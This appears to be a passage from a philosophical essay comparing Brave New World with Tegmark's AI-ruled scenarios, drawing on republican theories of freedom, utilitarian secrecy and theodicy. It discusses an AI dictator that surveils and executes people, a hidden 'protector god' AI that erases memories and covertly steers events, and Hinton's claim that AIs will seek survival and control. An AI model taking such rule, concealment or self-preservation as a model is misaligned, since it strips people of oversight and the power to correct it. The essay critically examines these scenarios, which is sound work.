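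Two of its examples show the difference. In the first, a young man takes Ecstasy at a party, tells a woman that he loves her and proposes marriage. He means it, and feels just as he might if he had really fallen in love. But nothing about the woman caused the feeling, and she would be foolish to accept. The second is a real patient called Sally, whose case the Council takes from the psychiatrist Peter Kramer. She had been painfully timid all her life. On Prozac she negotiated a promotion after eighteen years in the same job, began dating and got married. The Council thinks her happiness came from the things the drug enabled her to do, rather than from the drug itself.

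The Council draws two conditions for a healthy emotion from cases like these. The emotion should fit its cause, so that people feel joy at joyful events and sadness at sad ones. It should also be useful, so that shame or discontent moves people to change something. Soma fails both conditions. The Council says that soma severs "the feeling of happiness from leading a good life", and that people who take it cannot long for anything better. This argument does not rely on castes or electric shocks, so it would also apply to free and clever people who took the drug by choice.

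In other essays, Pearce answers that he wants to raise the whole scale of mood, not keep everyone at maximum bliss. People would move between good and very good, where they now move between good and terrible. Their moods would still respond to events. A setback would feel less wonderful than a success, and this difference would be enough for them to know that something had gone wrong. He calls these states "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". He points to people who are cheerful by temperament without being manic, and says there is no evidence that they are less intelligent or less kind than depressives.

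This deals with usefulness fairly well, if the biology works as Pearce hopes. A thermostat needs to register a change of temperature, wherever its scale starts. Whether it deals with fit is less clear. The Council discusses St Augustine, who wrote of the great sadness that flowed into him as he closed his dead mother's eyes. Suppose he had lived on Pearce's scale, and her death had brought him down from ecstasy to mere delight. His mood would have fallen at the right moment and for the right reason, but he would still have been delighted as he closed her eyes. Pearce sees the difficulty. He remarks that we would think little of a friend who said he might be sad if we died but would not let it spoil his whole day. He dismisses the thought as the product of a gloomy idea of what it is to be human, but that doesn't really answer it.

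The Council has its own difficulty, because if grief must reach a certain depth to be fitting, somebody has to say what that depth is. There is no single natural answer, since people already differ greatly in how strongly they feel things. A cheerful woman may mourn her mother for a shorter time than her gloomy brother does without having loved her any less. Augustine thought his own grief was excessive. The Council admits that emotions often come and go without reason, so it cannot treat the unaltered human temperament as the correct measure. But it can reasonably insist that some events should be bad for us, and should feel bad, if we care about anyone. On that point it seems right and Pearce wrong, although the bad feeling might be much briefer and less crushing than it often is now.

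If a man is lonely, a caretaker AI could help him meet people, or it could adjust his brain until he no longer minded. Adjusting his brain would be quicker and more reliable, and if the AI measured its success by how people felt, it would have no reason to do anything else. Deep attachment would then disappear without anyone abolishing the family. The Council's rule would prevent this. It would use mood drugs sparingly, to help people who cannot otherwise respond fittingly to what happens to them, which allows treatment for Sally and leaves Augustine his grief. A caretaker AI could follow the same rule, but it would have to decide where illness ends and ordinary unhappiness begins, which the Council concedes is not easy.

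## Open rule by a benevolent AI

Whoever decides where illness ends and ordinary unhappiness begins has power over other people, even if they decide well. In Tegmark's benevolent-dictator scenario, an AI makes such decisions for all of humanity, and everyone knows it. The scenario removes so much of what John disliked about the World State that almost the only objection left is that the ruler is unaccountable.

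### The bracelet and the sectors

In chapter 5 of *Life 3.0*, a single superintelligence runs the world and enforces strict rules designed to maximise its own model of human happiness. Its machines produce all the goods, and it has ended poverty and disease, so people live in luxurious leisure. Its makers foresaw that an AI told to maximise the happiness people report might put them all on a morphine drip, so they gave it a subtler definition of flourishing. It tries to work out what utopia would be like for creatures with our evolved preferences. Tegmark calls the result "a highly enriched zoo environment" and says that most people there find their lives fulfilling.

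Everyone wears a bracelet, or a more convenient implant, through which the AI can watch, punish, sedate or execute the wearer. Crime has almost disappeared because the AI sees nearly everything. People know they live in a dictatorship, and most think it is a good thing.

Since people want different things, the AI has divided the Earth into sectors. In the knowledge sector it teaches people anything they are capable of learning or, if they prefer, leads them close to a discovery and lets them make it themselves. The hedonistic sector has drugs without hangovers or addiction. In the traditional sector people grow their own food with no risk of famine. There are sectors for art, wildlife, computer games and virtual worlds, and many for particular religions, whose rules the AI strictly enforces. People can move between sectors, so someone can spend a week learning physics and the weekend at a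 party on the other side of the world.

No one in any sector may harm other people, make weapons or try to build a rival superintelligence. Each sector can add its own rules, though the libertarian sector has none. The AI carries out all punishments, because a person who punished another would be breaking the rule against harm. Someone who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. In Tegmark's example, two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can go to jail, or they can leave and never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. The AI executes some rule-breakers on the spot and retrains others in a prison sector.

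Tegmark acknowledges drawbacks. Some people want more children than the AI allows. Gun enthusiasts resent the ban on weapons, and some scientists resent the ban on building a superintelligence. Many people are outraged by what goes on in other sectors and worry that their children will move there. Some wish humans had more say in shaping their society, but they keep this to themselves because challenging the AI would be suicidal.

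Tegmark's zookeeper scenario is much bleaker. In Conn's summary, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. But Tegmark describes the dictator's subjects as living in a zoo too, and they have no more power over their keeper than the zookeeper's humans do. The scenarios differ in how well the AI treats people and how people feel about it. If unaccountable rule is bad only because it makes people miserable, it is bad only in the zookeeper scenario.

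### The coercion that remains

The dictatorship is a great improvement on the World State. Nobody starves embryos of oxygen or gives babies electric shocks. Children in every sector get a basic education, which includes learning that they are free to move to another sector. People can read *Othello* in the art sector and pray in the pious ones.

Tegmark's AI punishes more harshly than Mond does, though. It has an instant death penalty, whereas Mond exiles his dissidents. It also limits how many children people may have. Tegmark doesn't mention courts, appeals or any procedure for getting a rule changed.

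He says anyone who suffers does so by free choice, because the AI offers so many paths to happiness and meets everyone's material needs. The two women are counterexamples. They chose neither the rule nor the penalties, and they will suffer whichever penalty they pick. A couple who want a third child but aren't allowed one haven't chosen their disappointment either.

Popular approval is a better defence, but it would be hard to check. If people who want self-government keep quiet out of fear, anyone who asked around would overestimate support for the AI. Tegmark can stipulate that most of the praise for the AI is sincere because he is making up the story, but people living there would have trouble finding out how many of their neighbours agreed with them.

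### The slave of a kind master

Suppose that everyone did approve, and that the AI had not tampered with their minds to get this approval. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) explains why they might still be unfree. He belongs to a tradition called republicanism, which takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome. In an interview with Persuasion, he says that the Romans considered anyone with a master unfree, and that their favourite illustration was a slave with a kind master. This slave can do almost everything a free man can, but only as long as his master allows it.

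Pettit calls this condition domination. One agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it or making a credible threat. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could sack a worker for speaking out about politics but lets her speak as she wishes at election time. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty, because the employer ultimately decides whether she can speak without being punished.

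This doesn't make every exposure to other people's power a form of slavery. Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house, and he doesn't demand perfect protection for them. He thinks people have enough protection when they pass what he calls the eyeball test, meaning they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

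Governments interfere all the time, so republicans have to explain how anyone could be free under one. They answer that interference doesn't dominate people who control it. A tax imposed by a kindly king puts citizens under a master, but the same tax doesn't if they can contest it and dismiss the government that imposed it.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies all this to AI. He starts with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we were lucky, the computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks that even lucky pets are slaves. He considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it, more like a civil service than a parliament. This would help, but he points out that a legitimate government must also lose power when it fails to convince people, and that people's ultimate check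 on a government is their ability to overthrow it. Most writers on superintelligence assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI. So Sparrow expects people to pander to a friendly AI as dogs and cats do to their owners, and he doubts that looking into its CCTV cameras would reassure anyone.

Tegmark's silent dissenters clearly fail the eyeball test. The case of everyone else is less clear, since they might trust the AI completely and never think of flattering it. Pettit holds that people can be dominated without noticing or minding. Comparing two AIs that treat people in exactly the same way helps to test this claim.

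### Two towns

Imagine two towns, Norton and Sutton, each run by an AI. The AIs make identical decisions, such as closing a dangerous bridge or banning certain fireworks. The people of Norton can dismiss their AI by majority vote, and it cannot stop them, though they have never done so. The people of Sutton can complain to their AI, which listens politely, but they cannot remove it.

According to Pettit's theory, the people of Norton are free and the people of Sutton are not, even if nobody in either town would notice a difference on an ordinary day. Many people feel that this is at least partly right, but they may feel this only because they suspect that the Sutton AI will one day do something dreadful.

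Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, who defend the rival idea that freedom is the absence of interference, would explain the difference by arguing that your freedom now depends partly on how likely others are to stop you later (Shnayderman 2012, *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*). People exposed to unchecked power are more likely to meet with interference, so other things being equal they are already less free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, which Carter co-wrote, adds that we should also count combinations of actions. For example, a slave who must grovel before he may travel lacks a free man's option of travelling without grovelling.

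To test the reply with made-up numbers, suppose each AI has a fixed chance every year of going wrong and starting to ban things that people ought to be able to do. In Norton the voters notice and put things right after two years, while in Sutton the bad rule lasts for ever. The table gives how much bad rule each town would suffer, on average, in its first century.

| Yearly chance of going wrong | Norton | Sutton |
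|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 2 years | about 37 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | about a week | about 6 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | under 2 hours | about 2 days |

In the top row, Kramer and Carter can explain why it is better to live in Norton, because the vote cuts thirty-seven bad years to two. In the bottom row, the vote makes almost no practical difference, so they would have to say that the two towns are about equally free, while Pettit would say that the people of Sutton still have a master.

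The theories' verdicts differ more sharply if Norton replaces its AI with an elected human council that has a one-in-twenty chance each year of going wrong for two years. Norton can then expect to spend between nine and ten years of the century under bad rule. On the probability view, the people of Sutton, with their one-in-a-million AI, are much freer than the people of Norton. On Pettit's view they are less free, though he doesn't have to say that their lives are worse. I doubt that many people would move from Sutton to Norton for the sake of the council.

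Republicans reply that freedom depends on whether others can interfere, however unlikely they are to do so. A generous husband in a society that lets husbands control their wives still has power over his wife, and employers may treat her as subject to his control. But nobody can make interference impossible, since a stranger could always stab you in the street. Pettit and others therefore say that it must be impossible for people to interfere with impunity, and critics ask what proportion of stabbings must be prosecuted to meet that condition.

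Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett proposed a different test in 2019. Roughly, you can ignore the possibility that someone might interfere if people would not change their behavior in any important way once they all knew he never would. Learning that one husband is kind would change people's behavior a good deal in a patriarchal society but not much in San Francisco. In Tegmark's dictatorship, silent dissenters would speak openly if everyone learned that the AI would never punish criticism, so the AI dominates them. In Sutton, where people already trust their AI completely, the same news might change nothing, in which case the AI would not dominate them on this test. The encyclopedia entry reports the objections that the test is just a low probability threshold under another name and that it misses some real domination. For example, a husband may have complete power to keep his wife at home when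 everyone knows she is too ill and depressed to want to go out.

The probability reply thus accounts for most of the value of a vote, provided that people know the probability, but the people of Sutton don't. The engineers who built the AI, or the AI itself, may have told them that the chance is one in a million. Suppose they think there is one chance in ten that the true figure is one in a hundred. Their expected loss then rises from two days to nearly four years, almost all of it from the possibility that they have misjudged the AI. In Norton the same doubt adds about ten weeks to the expected loss. Being able to remove a ruler protects people who have misjudged that ruler, so it is most valuable when the ruler is hardest to understand.

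### Islands and sectors

People who cannot remove a ruler may still be able to leave. Mond's islands and Tegmark's sectors both offer a way out, and the sectors are better in most respects. Mond decides who goes to an island, and he refuses to let John go. People in the dictatorship can move whenever they like to any sector they haven't been banished from, and the AI makes sure children know they can move.

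The islands have one advantage over Tegmark's sectors, in that exiles live among people who reject the World State's way of life, and Mond could have continued his physics there. In Tegmark's world, people can choose almost everything about their surroundings, but the AI governs every sector. Even in the libertarian sector, which has no local rules, residents wear the bracelet and may not have as many children as they like or do the forbidden research.

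The ability to leave also restrains an ordinary ruler in a way it wouldn't restrain the AI. A king whose subjects emigrate loses taxes and soldiers, so he has a reason to treat them better. The AI loses nothing when people move from one sector to another. If it cares about their happiness, it may learn from their movements which sectors need improving, but it can use or ignore that information as it likes.

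Leaving can also be hard even with transport. A young woman in a pious sector may have to give up her parents and everyone she grew up with, as can happen in strict religious communities now. The AI deserves some credit for guaranteeing that she can go, but it also enforces the rules that make her want to leave, with far more power than any village elders ever had.

An AI could do better than Tegmark's by letting one sector govern itself and intervening there only to stop people from making weapons or rival AIs. Many of the silent dissenters might be content there. They would still depend on the AI to leave the sector alone, as the slave depends on his master, but they would get much more practice in running their own affairs, in case they ever needed it.

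### A mistake that nobody can correct

The AI maximises its *model* of human happiness, and the model might be wrong. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss this sort of danger in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in Forethought's 2025 series *Better Futures*, which is about how good the long-term future could be. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They argue that a single flaw could lose most of the value even this future might have had, although everyone living in it approves of it.

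Their historical point is persuasive. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women or savage punishments, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. An AI built in 1700 to satisfy the moral opinions of the day might have made slavery comfortable and permanent. The flaw in our own society may also be one that few of us notice, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest the treatment of farm animals, tens of billions of which live in misery every year. Tegmark's AI would probably grow meat without animals if people asked for it, but its goal of human happiness does not require it to care about animals.

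They also offer a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of many factors. If there are ten factors and a society scores 90 per cent on each, its value is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent of the maximum. That is below the 50 per cent needed for what they call a "mostly-great" future. If the factors added up instead, the same society would score 90 per cent. I think they need more argument for multiplying, because a world with no music would be poorer but not worthless. Multiplication does seem right for some factors, though, since good schools would add no value if the citizens weren't conscious.

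Whatever the right arithmetic, making one model of happiness permanent is dangerous. In another essay in the series, MacAskill suggests that we should act as though we had almost no idea what the best futures look like. He would aim for a society that keeps many options open and can steer itself towards better ones. Tegmark's dictator, by contrast, has already chosen a future for us and uses the preferences encoded in our genes only to decide how to reach it.

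The AI's makers could have tried to leave its goal open to revision, but then someone has to revise it. If only the AI can, people have to hope that it revises well. If nobody can, the AI will never drift from its original purpose, but it also can't correct a mistake in that purpose. Sparrow raises this problem for anyone who wants to guarantee friendliness by fixing an AI's motives in advance. If people can revise the goal whether or not the AI agrees, they have real power over it, and it is no longer a dictator.

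### When nobody needs your work

Robots that make Epsilons unnecessary also make all other workers unnecessary, and this makes unaccountable rule worse. The Controllers need workers, so they have to condition the Deltas never to strike. A strike would put no pressure on Tegmark's AI, because robots would do the work.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose this kind of leverage without any AI seizing power, and without anyone planning or wanting it. Governments and companies serve people fairly well, they think, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As machines take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to pay attention to people, and competition will push even reluctant ones to rely on machines. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what may happen, since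 a government that doesn't depend on taxing its people's work often takes less notice of them, although Norway shows that this isn't inevitable.

This is a problem for Norton too. Its people have a legal right to dismiss their AI, but if after fifty years nobody in the town knows how to run the waterworks or the hospital, using that right would leave them without safe water or hospital care. They would then be in much the same position as the people of Sutton, despite their legal right. To keep their power, they would have to keep enough skill to manage without the AI, or have another one ready to take over. Either would mean giving up some of the comfort that the AI was supposed to provide.

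### AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people will be able to keep this kind of power. On 12 August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that intelligent AI agents would soon want to stay alive and gain more control, according to Fortune (2025). He thinks companies are wasting their time trying to keep AI submissive, because it will be much smarter than people. He compared such an AI to an adult who can bribe a three-year-old with candy, ABC 17 News reports.

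Hinton's alternative is to build AI with something like maternal instincts. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *They’re going to be much smarter than us*. A mother is far more capable than her baby, yet the baby gets its way much of the time because she cares about it. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes this as a less intelligent being guiding a smarter one.

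Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, disagreed with this framing. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and doesn't think people should give up either because a tool is powerful.

Li has identified what is missing from the comparison. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it can't change her mind about what is good for it. Its crying works because she already cares, so it has the same kind of influence over her as the slave has over the kind master. Real mothers also answer to other people. Relatives interfere, doctors ask questions, and a court can take the child away. If all goes well, the baby grows up and leaves home. A mother who planned to keep her child dependent for ever would alarm everyone who knew her, however loving she was.

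Still, Li's reply doesn't cover what to do if Hinton is right that control will fail. In that case nobody can choose to live in Norton, and people need to make sure the Sutton AI is kind. Sparrow would say they should not build it. His advice is safer if everyone follows it, but it helps little if someone builds one anyway. Hinton's proposal is closer to advice on choosing a master than to a defense of having one.

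### The case for the dictator

Some defenders go further and say a good master might be acceptable. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow by asking whether we should also hope that God doesn't exist. God could interfere in anyone's life, nobody could overthrow him, and he would fail the eyeball test. If it would still be good for a perfectly good God to exist, domination can't always be a reason to hope a powerful being doesn't exist.

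The comparison with God helps Luck less than he hopes. God is perfectly good by definition in the argument, so people need no protection against his mistakes. An AI is built by a company or a government working to a deadline, and it could be flawed. People who trust God's judgement completely could therefore reasonably refuse to trust an AI's.

Luck's other argument is stronger. He imagines a future in which a friendly AI can never act against our interests. Humanity becomes decadent, grows afraid of losing its luxuries, and sets out to destroy or dominate every other civilisation in the galaxy. In a second version, the AI can stop us and does. Luck thinks this future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates us. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while still letting a good ruler step in when it is right to do so, but he isn't confident that a friendly AI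 would be the right kind of ruler.

Luck is surely right that people should not be free to commit atrocities. But a power to prevent atrocities is much narrower than the dictator's power to decide how many children a couple may have. Luck also cites the power that parents rightly have over their children, though he accepts that adults are different. Parental power shows how limited rightful power usually is. It covers people who can't yet look after themselves, outsiders can check it, and it ends when the children grow up.

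Republicanism itself provides a better argument for the dictator. Pettit distinguishes "horizontal" domination, by other citizens, from "vertical" domination, by the state. The bracelet practically ends the horizontal kind. No husband can trap his wife, no employer can threaten a worker who doesn't need a job, and no gang can take over a street. For a woman whose husband controls her money and movements, the AI might be the first power to let her look him in the eye. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he recommends.

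It may also matter that the AI isn't a person. Niko Kolodny, whose theory Pettit criticises, thinks that the worst thing about power is that it makes one person another's inferior, and that only natural persons can stand in this relation. If he is right, people in Tegmark's world live under one enormous power but remain equals, unlike the Epsilons in the World State. Kolodny grants that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in its own right, though he thinks it is less obviously wrong than being made someone's inferior.

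These arguments show that a benevolent dictator could be much better than many human governments, and for some people better than any government they are likely to get. But the objection to unaccountable rule still stands. John could make almost the same objection to the AI as to Mond, and in one respect he would have more reason to, because the Controllers, unlike the AI, are mortal, need workers and might disagree among themselves. The strength of the objection depends mostly on how sure people can be that the AI's model of their happiness is right. At present nobody could be sure enough to give up the power to correct it. If people somehow became sure, the only objection left would be that adults should run their own affairs even when something else would run them better. I think that claim is true, but not worth starting a war like the Nine Years' War over.

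An emergency might therefore justify handing power to an AI for a while, as Mond says war once justified the World State. The Romans, from whom Pettit takes his idea of freedom, appointed a dictator when the republic was in danger. They normally appointed him for no more than six months and expected him to give up power afterwards.

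## Hidden rule by a protector god

People who live under the benevolent dictator in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) know that it rules them. Tegmark also imagines an equally powerful AI, the protector god, that stays out of sight. He develops the idea from the Gatekeeper, an AI that exists only to stop anyone from building a rival. If people are willing to live with a Gatekeeper, he suggests, they could improve on it by having it discreetly look after them as well. The protector god knows practically everything and can do practically anything. It tries to make people as happy as possible, but only in ways that let them keep feeling in control of their own destiny.

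Tegmark explains the difference between the two rulers using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which has food and safety near the bottom. The dictator meets the basic needs flawlessly. The protector god aims to meet a higher need, people's sense that their lives have meaning and purpose, so it mostly lets them make their own decisions.

The god may start out in the open. Tegmark thinks this scenario could arise if engineers build a superintelligence and hand over control, and the AI later goes into hiding and erases people's knowledge that it exists. He spends only half a sentence on this, but it means that the first generation to live under the god would have known who was in charge until the AI altered their memories.

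### Small miracles

Once hidden, the god watches everyone closely and arranges small pieces of luck. Tegmark says that if it had existed in the 1930s, it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke once it understood what he intended. It could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would mistake for luck. It could also put ideas for useful inventions into people's minds while they sleep. The World State gave up trying to teach facts to sleepers, but the god would presumably have better technology.

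Tegmark mentions several drawbacks. Some religious people would like the protector god because it resembles the one they already believe in, but others would object that it was trying to outdo their own god or interfering with a divine plan in which people choose to do good. Technology would also lag far behind what the AI could provide, because people would have only what they could reinvent and understand with the help of subtle hints. The AI might even hold them back so that nobody had instruments good enough to detect it.

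The worst drawback is that the god must allow suffering it could prevent, because if every sick child recovered, people would soon realise that something was looking after them. Tegmark compares the god to the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who learn of German submarine attacks in advance but act on only some of the warnings, so that the Germans won't guess that anyone is reading their messages.

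The god's secrecy is harder to justify than the codebreakers'. The codebreakers hid their secret from an enemy, the Germans, who would have changed their codes and sunk more ships if they had discovered it. The god hides from the people it protects, and it could still help them if they found out, just as the dictator cures every disease openly. Discovery would only take away people's feeling that they run their own lives, so the children who die in the god's world die to protect that feeling. Historians have also been able to argue about the British decisions since the story was released in the 1970s, but nobody will ever be able to argue about the god's.

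Tegmark notes the resemblance to the old theological question of why a good God would allow suffering. Some religious scholars answer that God wants to leave people some freedom. Tegmark's answer for the AI is that "the perceived freedom makes humans happier overall". In a review, *Without God in this World, but with Hope in the Next*, White (2018) reports Tegmark's aside as the suggestion that a God who remedied all evil would destroy human freedom. That is close to the religious answer, but it leaves out the word "perceived". The AI values freedom only because it makes people happier, and for that they only need to believe they are free.

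### Feeling in control and being in control

A small boy with a toy steering wheel has no control over the car, even if he feels that he is driving it. The god's subjects are better off, because their choices usually do determine what happens. They are more like a learner driver whose instructor has a second set of pedals. If the instructor never touches the pedals, we may be inclined to say that the learner drove the whole way herself.

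The best-known example of this kind comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. His *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacks the principle that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In the example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will use threats, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him decide to do it. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones will do, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before he chooses one of the options. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

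Frankfurt says Jones is just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. Black's readiness to step in made no difference to what Jones did, so it would be unreasonable to deny Jones any praise he has earned. If this is right, people the god never interferes with deserve full credit for their good deeds and full blame for their crimes, even though the god would have stopped them from doing anything else.

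But Frankfurt also says of Jones that the action he performs "is not up to him". It is up to Jones only whether he does it on his own or because Black makes him. John Martin Fischer concludes in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that responsibility need not require control. His conclusion helps defend praise and blame in the god's world, but it doesn't show that the people there are in charge of anything.

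*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a set of lecture notes, gives a version of the story in which Black is a neuroscientist who has put a device in Jones's brain and wants Jones to vote for a certain candidate. Suppose Black had put a device in every voter's brain, and they all happened to prefer his candidate anyway. Each voter would have voted sincerely and would be answerable for the vote, but the country would not have chosen its government, because no other candidate could have won.

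Philosophers have argued for decades about whether Jones lacks the power to do otherwise, and *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* calls the whole literature a "philosophical dead end". The election case doesn't depend on settling this, because Black would have got his way whatever abilities each voter may keep.

### A chemist with hidden help

Unlike Black, who never has to act, Tegmark's god acts all the time. Suppose a chemist, Marta, is trying to make a malaria drug. The work has twenty steps, she has a four-in-five chance of getting each one right, and any uncorrected mistake will ruin the project. The god corrects some of her mistakes at night, for example by removing a contaminant from a flask. The numbers are made up, but we can use them to vary how often the god acts.

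| Share of mistakes the god corrects | Chance of success | Successes that needed the god | Steps corrected in an average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1% | none | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | about 2% | about 4 in 10 | 0.5 |
| Half | about 12% | about 9 in 10 | 2.2 |
| All | 100% | about 99 in 100 | 4 |

In the top row, Marta could be in the same position as Jones. The god might be ready to step in if she gave up malaria research to study suspicious coincidences, but she never considers it. If she makes the drug, she deserves all the credit. In the bottom row, she cannot fail, and a prize for the discovery would be a little embarrassing, even though she did sixteen of the twenty steps without help.

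In the third row, the god corrects half of Marta's mistakes. When she succeeds, she has done about eighteen of the twenty steps herself, but nine times out of ten she would have failed without the god's help. So the god could leave people nearly all the work and still decide which projects succeeded. Marta would experience her career as hard work with a bit of luck.

Scientists have always needed luck. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because a mould got into one of his dishes. If the god had put it there, Fleming would still have noticed what it was doing to the bacteria, and his part in the discovery would have been just as clever. This is a good reply to the claim that hidden help makes people's achievements worthless. Unlike chance, though, the god has a policy about which discoveries people should make, and it could also keep moulds out of the dishes of anyone whose research it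 wanted to fail.

Marta also learns the wrong lessons from hidden corrections. If she leaves a flask uncovered and the experiment works anyway, she will go on leaving flasks uncovered and her students will copy her, so the god will have more and more mistakes to correct. It could avoid this by correcting only slips that nobody could learn from, or by letting her fail until she worked out what was wrong, but then it would be helping her much less. Correcting her flask at least doesn't interfere with her mind. If the god sent her the formula in a dream, or made her forget an awkward result, she could no longer rely even on her own reasoning.

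### Mond's safe

Unlike Mond, the protector god does not need to lock books in a safe. People in its world can read what they like, worship as they like and criticise their governments in the newspapers. They seem much better informed than Mond's citizens.

The World State is fairly open about who is in charge, and the Director even shows students how his staff stunt the embryos. It does hide serious things, but a curious person could discover some of them. When John asks Mond direct questions, he gets mostly straight answers.

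No book in the god's world contains its secret, because everyone who might have written it down has forgotten it. Historians would make honest mistakes as a result. If the god had killed Hitler in 1935, they would have attributed his death to his blood pressure and argued about how much one man's death had changed. If the god prevented a war, they would credit the diplomats' good sense. The diplomats would believe this too, and might handle the next crisis with too much confidence.

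The god hides only one fact, but that fact affects how people understand nearly everything else. Mond's citizens are ignorant of many facts, but they could at least work out whom to blame. A person in the god's world who wanted to change how it was run would go into politics and spend her life trying to influence people who were not running it. The god has the same unchecked power as the dictator and so dominates people just as much, but people under the dictator know who rules them.

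### Government House

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have understood the god's reasons. He was a utilitarian, meaning he thought the right action was the one that produced the most happiness overall. He saw that an action might do good only if nobody knew about it, and concluded that it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. He published this opinion in a book, adding, in a passage reproduced in a Pomona College handout, that it "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

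Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In the introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) describe it as an arrangement in which a utilitarian elite controls a society where most people may not share its beliefs. They say that some past utilitarians recommended such arrangements and even took part in them, but that few would welcome them now and nobody else has good reason to.

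Part of their case is practical: they doubt that a society, or even one person in her own head, could keep its ruling theory and its everyday morality apart for long. This is a fair worry about colonial officials, who might reveal the secret in gossip or memoirs, but it hardly applies to an AI that never reveals anything. The protector god would make Government House work properly for the first time, so the objection to it can't be that the secret will come out.

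Sen and Williams's deeper complaint is that utilitarianism values people's plans and choices only for their effects on total utility. They say that individual persons count for no more in the theory than individual petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption. This complaint applies to the god, which lets Marta run her own laboratory because she is happier that way. If it found that she would be just as happy with a convincing imitation, it would have no reason to prefer the real one.

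Brad Hooker notes in *Publicity in morality* that the idea that moral rules must be fit for everyone to know is now usually associated with the American political philosopher John Rawls, who traced it to Kant. In Rawls's just society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice, knows that others accept them, and has good reason to believe that the main institutions follow them. Rawls also has a stronger version, the full publicity condition, which is the subject of *Putting the Philosopher in the Model* (2021). This condition requires that people can also find out the facts and reasoning that justify the principles. The god's world fails both versions because, even if its people have an excellent constitution that everyone understands, that constitution doesn't describe the institution with the most power over them.

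In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick against Williams and Rawls. They think it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend in public. Small cases support them. If a man is too proud to accept money, a friend who pays off his debt anonymously has probably done something kind. It would be absurd to say that she wronged him because her plan depended on his not finding out.

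But she hid one act from one man, and he could have found out. A government with undercover police hides much more, and people accept this, if they do, because they can read in the law that such police exist and what they may do. They know about the practice but not each operation, whereas the god hides both. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi 2020) defines an esoteric moral theory roughly as one that some people ought not to believe. Even keeping such a theory secret would hide less than the god does. Marta could be a follower of Sidgwick who thinks that wise rulers should deceive people for their own good and still not know that one was deceiving her.

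Perhaps people could vote beforehand to set up a protector god and let it erase their memory of the vote. This would be far better than Tegmark's version, in which nobody asks them. Still, their grandchildren would not have agreed to the arrangement, and the voters could never change their minds because they would not remember the decision.

### Why a god might hide

The best defence of concealment comes from religion. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the British philosopher of religion John Hick argued that God created immature people, not perfect ones who then fell into sin, and put them in a world that is "challenging and therefore person-making" (quoted in exapologist, 2008, *Notes on Hick's "Soul-Making Theodicy"*). Hick thought that goodness people achieve by facing temptation and hardship is worth more than goodness they have from the start. He also thought that God has to keep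 what he called an epistemic distance, leaving the world ambiguous enough that people can reasonably explain it without him. If God's existence were obvious, people would have little choice about how to respond. Hick also thought that if God had made people unable not to love him, there would be something "inauthentic" about the result (quoted in Peped, *Evaluating Hick's idea of Epistemic Distance*).

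A defender of the protector god could adapt this to a village on a flood plain. If the villagers know that a god will hold back the water, they won't build a dyke. If they don't know, they will have to learn some engineering, settle their quarrels about who pays, and turn out on wet nights to pile up sandbags. They will become more capable and probably better neighbours. Suppose the dyke then holds without help. The god was there all along, as Black was, but the villagers' gains are real, and they made them only because they didn't know about the god.

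This is a strong argument, because effort depends on what people believe, and concealing the god's help therefore protects it. Few of us would practise the piano if we thought someone would secretly play the difficult bits for us. Danger, however, depends on what the god would actually do. If the god would have held back the water anyway, the villagers were never at risk, however frightened they were. They are at real risk only if the god is prepared to let the dyke break, and then some of them may drown.

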